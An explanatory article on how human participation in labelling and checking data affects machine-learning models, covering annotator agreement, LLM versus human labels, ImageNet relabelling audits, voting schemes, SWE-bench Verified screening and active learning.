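# Human-in-the-loop model development and when human participation improves data and models

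## Where people take part in building a model, and how to test whether it helped

Human-in-the-loop development means building a machine-learning model in repeated steps, with people supplying, checking or correcting what the model learns from or is tested on. These people may be paid crowd workers, experts, volunteers or the system's eventual users. "Human in the loop" also commonly refers to a person who approves or vetoes the decisions of a system already in use. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the loop metaphor, accepts the word "loop" where human feedback improves a machine's later classifications, but adds that such learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight".

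Developers have no agreed list of stages for building a model, but according to *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025), the same stages recur across competing schemes: defining a problem, collecting and labeling data, training a model, evaluating it, releasing it and monitoring it. In practice, developers move back and forth between these stages, revising the data when a test goes badly. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026) describes this cycle and cautions that including a person in it does not by itself make their participation effective.

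### A tweet classifier from task to release

Security analysts follow the social network X because news of software vulnerabilities often appears there before any formal advisory, but they cannot read every post. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that filters posts by labeling each one relevant or irrelevant.

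Building a filter for tweets about security threats starts with choosing the task. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) separates finding out whether an AI component would improve on the status quo from translating the need into technical choices. People can contribute goals and rules. For this filter, the rule was that a relevant tweet contains concrete threat information, such as a particular vulnerability, a piece of malware or an active attack. General commentary about security does not count.

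People who know a field can also help collect the data, by naming sources that the developers missed or writing new examples of a kind that rarely turns up. Kurniawan and colleagues collected tweets from 112 accounts belonging to researchers, security vendors, agencies and news outlets, and had 13,451 left after removing duplicates and non-English tweets. The choice of accounts matters because a filter built on established sources may do badly on new ones.

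Then annotators, the people who label, rank or write data for a model, go to work. Two with security expertise independently labelled the same 2,000 tweets and agreed on 1,897 of them, or 95%. That figure flatters them a little, because two people guessing would also agree quite often. Measures of inter-annotator agreement therefore usually correct for chance. The one used here, Cohen's kappa, is

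κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share that chance alone would produce. About 62% of the agreed tweets were relevant. Two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree on 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53%, of the tweets. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), about 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

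The researchers threw out the 103 disputed tweets and used the labels on the rest as gold labels, meaning labels treated as correct for measurement. Every later score therefore describes performance only on tweets that two experts found clear enough to agree about.

The researchers set aside 400 of the 1,897 gold tweets as a test set for measuring the finished models and used the other 1,497 as the training set. The two sets must not overlap, because a model could then score well by memorising answers. The researchers fine-tuned four existing language models that already specialised in security text, which means they trained them further on the 1,497 tweets. Besides supplying labels for training, people can correct a model's mistakes or compare two outputs and pick the better one. Comparison is the usual method for chatbots, where a reward model learns from people's choices to score answers.

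In testing, people supply the gold labels and decide which errors matter. The main score here was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant tweets that the model flags). Kurniawan and colleagues care more about recall, since a missed threat is usually worse for an analyst than a false alarm. The meaning of a score also depends on the rule from the start of the project. They gave a version of their rule as written instructions to Llama-3.3-70B, a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and follow instructions. Its F1 was 92 out of 100 on their own tweets and 72 on an older collection of threat tweets. They suspect that the older collection was based on a broader idea of a threat than theirs.

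After release, users can report errors, and their corrections can enter the next training set.

An analyst who labels tweets helps to build the filter, but has no say in whether it should exist, whose posts it covers or which mistakes are tolerable. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the people affected should have a say in these questions about goals at every stage, beginning with whether to build the system at all. In their example, people might consent to a filter for job applications only if the finished system shows sufficiently little bias, so somebody has to choose the measure of bias and the threshold beforehand. Accuracy cannot show whether such a decision was good, because the labels that define accuracy already reflect the decision. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, list better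 algorithm performance as only one aim of participation, alongside better processes and collective exploration.

### Better data, a better model and satisfied participants

"Human participation helped" can mean that the data improved, with labels closer to the truth or covering more of the cases that matter. It can also mean that the model improved, scoring higher on a sound test, or that the participants were satisfied and trusted the result. People often treat one of these as evidence for another.

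Annotation errors can lower the quality of a dataset without lowering the performance of a model trained on it. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers, students and an LLM each labeled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, while an expert revised existing labels for them. Two other annotators with experience of the task wrote gold labels for a separate test set of 924 sentences. In the easier task, annotators marked which aspects of a restaurant the reviewer judged in each sentence, and how. Two students misread the instructions and marked aspects that the sentence never mentioned as "neutral". Agreement among the students dropped to 63 out of 100, compared with 79 for the crowd workers. Yet a fine-tuned Llama model scored 85.7 with the students' labels and 85.6 with the crowd's. Three students labeled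 each sentence and the majority label was used, which probably removed most of the errors.

The harder task also required marking the exact words that named each aspect. On this task, the same Llama model scored 65.5 with crowd labels, 66.2 with LLM labels, 69.3 with student labels and 71.5 with the expert's. The LLM's labels had by far the highest agreement, at 90, compared with 72 for the two people who wrote the gold labels. But the 90 measures agreement between repeated runs of one model, which can be high even if the model repeats the same mistakes. Labels that are stable across runs can also change when the task is set up differently. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) treats reliability over repeated runs and sensitivity to task design as separate properties of LLM labels, and neither establishes that the labels are valid.

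Participants' opinions can drift even further. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) reported three experiments with systems that never changed. In one, 107 crowd workers reviewed three rounds of 30 pictures in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, correctly on exactly 80% of the pictures in every round. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted and redrew boxes. In both groups, the researchers told some people that the system would learn from their answers between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable.

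Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy fell between the first round and the third, though the system had not changed. Those who redrew boxes perceived a worse trend than those who only marked answers. In this experiment, giving feedback made no statistically significant difference to trust or estimated accuracy (reported p = 0.050 for accuracy), although the paper's abstract states that it lowered both. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference either.

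The stronger claim comes from an earlier experiment with 153 people, reported in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). People who corrected boxes trusted the system less and rated it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. The 2026 experiment reuses some of the 2020 data, so it is not an independent replication.

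The other two experiments in the 2026 paper, with 144 crowd workers and 94 students, used passages from history and computer science textbooks. The classifier was again right 80% of the time in each round. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected its answers, and some also edited the list of five words shown as the explanation for each answer. The kind of feedback made no significant difference to trust or to estimated accuracy, but this time the accuracy estimates rose over the rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that redrawing a box feels like cleaning up an obvious mistake, whereas choosing the relevant words is a matter of opinion and feels like teaching. That remains a guess, since the text task differed from the face task in other ways, including the explanations.

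A developer who relied on these participants' impressions would have wrongly recorded a decline in one project and an improvement in the other. People can notice large changes, as they did in the 2020 experiment when accuracy moved by 20 points. But gains from human labelling are often only a few points, and detecting those requires measuring the model.

### What a fair comparison needs

In an invented example, a classifier is right on 80% of test items. Its developers add 5,000 human labels and retrain it, and accuracy rises to 84%. If 5,000 labels from a cheaper source would have raised accuracy to 83%, then three of the four points come from having more labels of any kind, and one comes from using human labels. On a test set of 1,000 items, that one point is ten items, so it could also be luck.

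The benefit of human labels depends on what the comparison holds equal. Kurniawan and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to label the 11,451 tweets that their experts had not labelled, then trained the same four models on different sets of labels. The table gives the average F1 over five training runs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | 1,497 human labels | 1,497 LLM labels | 11,451 LLM labels | Human and LLM labels together |
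|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 95.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| CySecBERT | 95.1 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| SecRoBERTa | 93.5 | 90.2 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| SecureBERT-2.0 | 94.7 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 94.5 |

At equal volume the human labels lead by 2.9 to 3.3 points. Against 7.6 times as many LLM labels, the lead shrinks to between 1.1 and 2.3. Somebody who already has the LLM labels faces a different question, namely what the 1,497 human ones would add, and the answer runs from almost nothing for CTI-BERT to about two points for SecureBERT-2.0. (With five runs per model, none of the pairwise differences could have reached conventional statistical significance.)

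These columns don't compare the sources at equal cost. The whole LLM side of the project cost less than 70 US cents, which buys very little of an expert's time. A budget equal to the human one would have paid for a much stronger labelling model than Llama-3.3-70B, which dates from 2024, and the human lead might have been smaller. LLM labelling isn't always cheap, though. For the restaurant reviews, Donhauser and colleagues paid about 41 pence per sentence for three crowd workers. They put the cost per sentence at no more than a quarter of a US cent for an LLM on their own hardware, but about 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro, a leading commercial model.

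Random assignment also helps separate the effect of the annotators from the effect of the material they label. If experts label one batch of tweets and students another, a difference in the labels could come from either. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a labelling screen, all covering the same 3,000 tweets. The share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the versions. When models trained on these labels were tested on detecting offensive language, their balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two categories) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%. The lowest figure came from the screen that asked about hate speech and offensive language together. This three-point spread from screen layout is about as large as the human lead in the tweet study, though the measures differ. The result of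 comparing human labels with machine labels can therefore depend on which screen the annotators used.

The test set should also come from a different procedure than the training data. The tweet study is weak here because the same two experts labelled both the human training set and the test set. A model trained on their labels could learn their habits along with the task, and both would raise its test score. Models can learn such habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), a model could often tell which annotator had written an example in CommonsenseQA, a set of questions, with F1 scores of 76 to 91, though it struggled on another dataset. The paper's remedy was to test on examples from annotators who had written none of the training data. The problem does not appear everywhere. Kern and colleagues tested each model on labels from all five screens and found no advantage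 when training and test screens matched. A more demanding check is an out-of-domain test, which uses data from a different source than the training data. For the tweet filter, that would mean tweets from accounts outside the original 112.

Finally, labelled data usually stays in use longer than the model it was collected for. This matters most in active learning, where a model selects the items that people label, because the selection may suit only that model. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) describes how to test for this by collecting data with one model, training a successor on it, and comparing the result with training on the same number of randomly chosen items. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, tried 72 such combinations. The selected data beat random data in 40, made no clear difference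 in 15 and did worse in 17. When they excluded the first 500 labels of each run from the comparison, only five combinations did worse. Fifteen of the original 17 failures came from two of the four datasets, and on one of the others every transfer succeeded.

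## Crowd labels and expert checks in ImageNet and SWE-bench Verified

Two experts were enough to label 2,000 tweets about security threats, but ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image-recognition models, needed a crowd. Its builders planned to illustrate about 40,000 nouns, with roughly 10,000 candidate pictures per noun and about three people checking each picture. In *Where have we been?*, a set of slides on the project's history, Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) estimated that one person looking at two pictures a second would need 19 years of non-stop work to do all the checking. The builders also considered letting algorithms do part of the labelling, but thought that a machine-made dataset could only match the best algorithms of its time. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries did the checking between 2007 and 2010 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace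 for small paid tasks.

### How the crowd checked the pictures

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took ImageNet's categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They entered each category's names into several image search engines, in English and in translation, but only about one result in ten matched the category. Workers then checked the candidate pictures. For the category "Burmese cat", for example, they saw a set of pictures with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the ones that contained a Burmese cat.

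Workers disagreed more about Burmese cats than about cats, so the number of votes varied by category. Deng and colleagues first had at least ten workers vote on each picture in an initial sample, then used those votes to estimate how likely a picture was to match its category after any given tally. Two yes votes and no objections gave 97% confidence for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat". Workers then voted on each remaining picture until it reached a preset level of confidence. The paper mentions no standard for these estimates other than the votes themselves, so a mistake that most workers shared would have counted as correct.

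Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people check pictures from 80 categories at each level of the hierarchy, and reported that 99.7% were correctly labelled. They also found that a simple matching method recognised animals from 16 categories better with the crowd-checked pictures than with the raw search results, even though checking leaves far fewer pictures.

ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The challenge was a yearly contest that used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories and gave each picture a single correct label. Its 2012 validation set of 50,000 pictures became the usual test set for image-recognition models, and researchers have since audited it repeatedly.

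### What voting can fix

Repeated votes help because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability p. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any one of the three may be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The majority vote of three independent annotators is right 78.4% of the time if each is right 70% of the time, but only about 42.5% if each is right 45% of the time, which is worse than any of them alone. Seven annotators at 70% reach about 87%, which is still less accurate than one annotator who is right 90% of the time. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a scheme that took the majority vote of seven crowd workers, but used only three trained annotators for difficult categories and one for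 easy ones.

The formula assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all annotators mislabel the same fifth of the pictures and each labels 87.5% of the others correctly. Each is still right 70% of the time, but a vote of three is now right only about 77% of the time. Adding voters cannot raise accuracy above 80%, whereas it would approach 100% if mistakes were independent.

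ImageNet's procedure invited shared mistakes. Workers judged one proposed label at a time, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out, and did not choose among alternatives. "Passenger car" seems a reasonable label for a picture of a school bus until somebody offers "school bus". (On subjective questions such as what counts as hate speech, voting has the further drawback of discarding disagreement that may itself be informative.)

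Majority voting also gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method to correct this. It starts with rough answers, such as the majority votes, and compares each annotator's labels with them to estimate how often that person errs and which mistakes they tend to make. It then recalculates how likely each answer is, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

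In the simplest case, where a single accuracy p describes each annotator, a vote gets the weight log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time says yes, two who are right 60% of the time say no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The yes vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes. Each no vote gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for no, or 2.25 to 1 together. Dividing 9 by 2.25 leaves odds of 4 to 1 for yes, so the annotator who said yes is probably right. An annotator who is right 45% of the time gets a slightly negative weight.

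The method still assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. When annotators share a mistake, their agreement makes them appear reliable and makes the one who answered correctly appear careless.

### Relabelling ImageNet

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) changed both the question put to crowd workers and the voting. They collected candidate labels from a varied group of models and added the original label. Where every model agreed with the original, they kept it, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 pictures to check. Five crowd workers then saw each remaining picture with up to eight candidate labels side by side and answered yes, no or maybe for each label. For example, "school bus" could now appear next to "passenger car".

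Beyer and colleagues combined the answers with the Dawid-Skene method. For animals, which non-experts often confuse, they counted the original label as a sixth vote. They found that Dawid-Skene did better than simple majority voting, which reached 90.8% precision and 71.8% recall against a gold standard of 256 pictures labelled by five computer vision experts. The method produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The other 3,163 pictures received no label and were excluded.

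The original ImageNet labels were acceptable for only about 90% of the relabelled pictures. Relabelling barely changed the ranking of the 30 models compared, with two neighbouring pairs swapping places and one tie breaking. The gaps between models changed more. NoisyStudent led BiT-L by 0.83 percentage points on the old labels but by only 0.01 on the new ones. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 of a point on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half.

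Part of the reason is that the best models had learned patterns in how the images were labelled. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet categories too. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the top models matched it 71.1% of the time.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets. They predicted a label for every item using a model that had not been trained on that item's own label. They then estimated how often each category is mistaken for each other one, and flagged the items where the model most strongly favoured a different label. Five Mechanical Turk workers checked each flagged item, except in the two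 largest sets (QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews), where only a random sample of the flagged items was checked. The workers saw the original label and the model's, and said whether one, both or neither applied. The original label counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it.

| Test set | Contents | Flagged by the model | Confirmed by workers | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | sketches | 6,825,383 | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |
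| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
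| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |

Removing the errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 pictures for which workers agreed on a different label, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models reproduce systematic labelling errors more closely, so a noisy test set could lead a developer to pick the wrong model.

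There is reason to be careful with this reversal, because the ImageNet errors were flagged using a ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, and the corrected labels were its own predictions. Similar models would do well on those pictures even if large models had no special tendency to copy errors.

Both audits used models to select the pictures that people reviewed, so they could miss errors that the models shared. Northcutt and colleagues measured how much was missed by having experts review 1,934 ImageNet pictures. The experts spent 67 seconds on each picture, compared with five for crowd workers. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged pictures, which implies about 20% for the whole validation set. In more than half of those cases, the original label was correct but incomplete. Crowd workers and experts found errors in nearly the same share of the flagged pictures (42.2% and 41.4%),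 but crowd workers accepted the model's alternative label for 24.7%, compared with 17.7% for experts, who more often rejected both labels.

The most thorough audit so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026). Seven trained annotators revised the category definitions as they worked and could consult model suggestions. The audit found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. It also found that a third of the pictures deserve more than one label.

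One ImageNet picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost the same. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. More votes from people who cannot tell the two snakes apart would not have helped identify it.

The new labels changed the ranking somewhat more than the earlier audits had. Of the ten models tested, the top two and the bottom three kept their places, but EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth and DINOv3 from fifth to seventh. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 gained five to six points, whereas models trained specifically on ImageNet gained at most 1.2. This difference is consistent with the specialised models having learned some of the old labelling errors. However, the old and new scores are not strictly comparable, because a model now gets credit for naming any of several correct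 objects.

### When specialists discuss their disagreements

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared voting with discussion in grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it on five levels from photographs of the back of the eye. Three retina specialists graded a set of photographs independently, then discussed every photograph on which they had differed until they agreed. Three ophthalmologists, eye doctors without that further specialisation, graded the same photographs without discussion.

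The agreed grades served as the reference for the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade. Individually, the specialists found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. By majority vote, they found 88.1%, close to the 87% or so that the formula predicts if their mistakes were independent. The majority missed 25 of 210 cases, and in 22 of those it had seen no disease at all.

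The ophthalmologists found between 74.9% and 76.4% of the cases individually and 83.8% by majority vote. Expertise alone seems to have made little difference here, since the average specialist found 77% and the average ophthalmologist 75.5%. The two majority votes are harder to compare because the specialists also produced the reference, which favours their own earlier grades. That reference was a consensus based on photographs, and no independent medical test confirmed it.

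Discussion could correct two kinds of error that voting would leave in place. The first occurs when two graders overlook a tiny bulge in a blood vessel and a third notices it. In a discussion, the third can point it out and the others can look again, whereas a vote overrules the grader who was right. Missed bulges accounted for 69 of the 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' vote and the specialists' consensus. The second is a mistake that recurs across many photographs. For example, dust on a camera lens can look like disease, and confusion over such marks accounted for another 39 differences. The specialists also found that the official definitions left gaps between grades, and they agreed on more precise definitions.

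Because discussion takes so much time, Krause and colleagues used it to grade only 3,737 of the photographs for developing their model. They trained the model on about 1.7 million photographs with ordinary grades and used the agreed grades to choose its settings, such as image resolution. Judged against the specialists' consensus, the chance that the model would score a diseased eye above a healthy one rose from 0.942 for an earlier version to 0.986. They say the agreed grades contributed substantially to this improvement, but they also added training data and changed the model's design, so it is unclear how much the grades contributed.

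### Screening coding problems in 2024

SWE-bench is a benchmark that tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Each item gives the model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it was before the fix. Tests that the model cannot see then check its solution. These tests were written for the original human fix, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well.

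OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a bug report about a program that ignored one of its settings. The test required a warning in the exact words that the original developers had settled on in a discussion the model could not read.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Each candidate had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's own engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions.

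OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, rather than the majority, and removed any problem that scored 2 or 3 on either question. If each developer independently notices a flaw 70% of the time, this rule catches 97.3% of flawed problems, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote. It also removes more good problems. If each developer wrongly objects to 10% of the good ones, the strict rule removes 27.1% of them, compared with 2.8% for a majority vote. OpenAI could accept this loss because it had more problems than it needed.

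The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the problems, or about 1,160, for these or other defects. It chose 500 of the rest, keeping as many of the longer tasks as possible, and called the set SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one, with no change to the model. Part of the rise could have come from an easier mix of problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. A rough calculation from the two scores suggests that GPT-4o could solve about 8% of the rejected problems. The developers evidently removed some solvable problems, but mostly ones that a model was very unlikely to pass.

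### The 2026 audit

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability, and by early 2026 the best score was 80.9%. That February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 benchmark problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every objection.

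They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the original fix. One test, for example, required a function named "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description did. For example, one original fix dealt with three bugs, but the model received a description of only one. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

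Because OpenAI selected the problems that gave its model trouble, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. If no model could pass any of those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

The 2024 developers had looked for these flaws. The strict rule should have caught nearly all of them if each developer was good at spotting flaws and the three missed different ones. If the developers worked independently, each would have had to overlook about 40% of the flaws for 82 to get through while about 1,160 were caught. All three may have tended to miss the same flaws, because noticing that a test is too narrow requires thinking of a valid solution that it would reject. By 2026, OpenAI could use repeated failed attempts to decide where to look. Expert review has also missed errors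 elsewhere, including wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

The other problem was that models had been trained on some of the answers. The bug reports and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the software version that had introduced the setting.

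Unfair tests made this worse. When a test required a name that the problem didn't state, a model had to guess the name or remember it, so the flawed problems favored models that had seen the answers. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that such exposure was likely. The developers who reviewed the problems judged whether each one was clear and its tests were fair, but those checks could not detect exposure, which differs between models. A problem that is a sound test for one model can test only memory in another that has seen the answer.

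OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor because it found fewer and milder signs that models had already seen that benchmark's problems. OpenAI also plans to invest in problems that experts write privately, which models are less likely to train on but which require much more human work.

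## Human labels, machine labels and the choice of what to label in a hate speech study

Labels cost more when several people label each item. A developer on a fixed budget can use active learning, which asks people to label only the most useful items, or have an LLM do the labelling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on detecting hostility towards immigrants in comments on German politics, a task on which people often disagree.

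### Two questions about each comment

The researchers collected 467,660 comments from the TikTok accounts of six German parties. They removed duplicates, comments without words and comments in other languages, which left 277,902. They then used Llama-3.3-70B to pick out the 25,974 that discussed immigration.

The aim was a small, cheap classifier that flags hostility towards immigrants but leaves criticism of immigration policy alone. In a first trial, ten crowd workers answered a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant. They agreed only a little more often than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.175. Hakimi and colleagues then split the judgement in two:

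- Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
- Does it portray these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes or by blaming them for economic problems?

A comment counts as anti-immigrant only if both answers are yes. One commenter, a self-described foreigner, wrote of never having been unemployed. All six annotators in the main study agreed that this comment mentioned immigrants without portraying them negatively. They split four to two over a comment that the AfD, a party opposed to immigration, "is against criminal Ukrainians". Their overall agreement, again corrected for chance, was 0.49 on 200 early comments and 0.43 on 950 later ones. The first trial used different annotators, so the new questions may not account for all of the improvement.

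The six annotators labelled 5,000 comments. Three to six people judged each of 1,200 comments, and the majority answers became the gold labels. The other 3,800 each received one person's label and formed the human training set. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, received the annotators' guidelines and answered the same two questions for the whole pool. The researchers then trained four encoders, small language models suited to sorting text into categories, under seven conditions. The LLM costs below are for GPT-5.2.

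| Labels from | Comments chosen by | Number of labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | active learning | 530 | $44 |
| People | random selection | 530 | $44 |
| People | full training set | 3,800 | $316 |
| LLM | active learning | 530 | $0.57 |
| LLM | random selection | 530 | $0.57 |
| LLM | the same full training set | 3,800 | $4.10 |
| LLM | whole pool, minus the gold comments | 24,774 | $28 |

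The $316 for human training labels is probably too high, because Hakimi and colleagues spread their total human bill of $416 evenly over 5,000 comments, although the gold comments needed three to six judgements each and the training comments only one. If the bill is spread over all 8,150 judgements instead, the training labels cost about $194 and the gold labels about $222. GPT-5.2 is still far cheaper. But a project that trained on its labels would still have to pay people for the gold ones, so the total labelling bill would fall from $416 to about $250, a much smaller saving than the tenfold one the paper reports for training labels.

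### How active learning chooses

Active learning begins with a few labelled items, in this case 30 comments. The developers train a classifier on them and use it to predict a label for every other comment. A formula ranks those comments by how useful their labels are likely to be. People label the top 50, the developers retrain the classifier on everything labelled so far, and the cycle repeats. After ten rounds the training set holds 530 comments.

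The most common ranking formula is entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the predicted probability of each category and the sum runs over the categories. A comment that the classifier considers equally likely to be hostile or harmless has an entropy of 1 bit. For a 95/5 prediction, the entropy is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. The 50/50 comment therefore goes to the annotators first.

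A simple case shows why this might save labels. Suppose comments could be lined up from the friendliest to the most hostile, and the classifier only had to find the point where hostility begins. Each time someone labels the comment in the middle of the uncertain stretch, that stretch halves, so ten labels reduce it to about a thousandth of its original length. Ten random labels would typically leave more than a tenth. According to *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a page of MIT CSAIL course notes, the error in such a case shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ with n chosen labels and to 1/n with n random ones.

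With real comments, a classifier can be uncertain for reasons that another label won't fix. People may be just as divided about the comment, or its meaning may depend on a video that the annotators cannot see. Annotators may also have labelled similar comments inconsistently by mistake.

Another method in the study, BALD, tries to distinguish ambiguous comments from those the classifier hasn't yet learned to classify. It runs the classifier ten times, with different random parts switched off, and subtracts the average entropy of the ten predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. If every run predicts 50/50, the result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which suggests that the comment itself is ambiguous. If five runs predict 95/5 and five predict 5/95, the average prediction is still 50/50, but the result is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. A label is more likely to help in this second case because the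 runs give confident but conflicting predictions.

### Which labels trained the better classifier

The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two categories, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each figure is the average of ten training runs. "One question" is a separate test in which GPT-5.2 judged in a single step whether a comment was anti-immigrant.

| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
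|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | 74.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 72.4 |
| Whole pool, GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2, one question | 70.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| Whole pool, GPT-5.2, one question | 73.9 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 74.2 |
| 3,800 Qwen3.5 | 70.8 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 69.2 |
| Whole pool, Qwen3.5 | 73.9 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| 530 human, chosen by entropy | 71.4 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 70.4 |
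| 530 human, chosen at random | 69.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 | 70.2 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2's labels were about as good as the human ones on three encoders and 3.4 points better on ModernGBERT, while Qwen3.5's were worse on all four. With the whole pool labelled, GPT-5.2's labels beat the human ones by 2.4 to 4.5 points on three encoders, and Qwen3.5's roughly matched them.

In the tweet study by Kurniawan and colleagues, human labels outperformed an equal number of machine labels. But those human labels came from security experts, with disputed tweets removed, whereas each TikTok label came from a single crowd worker on a more contentious task. GPT-5.2 is also a much stronger labeller than the Llama model in the tweet study. Either difference could explain why the two studies' results differ.

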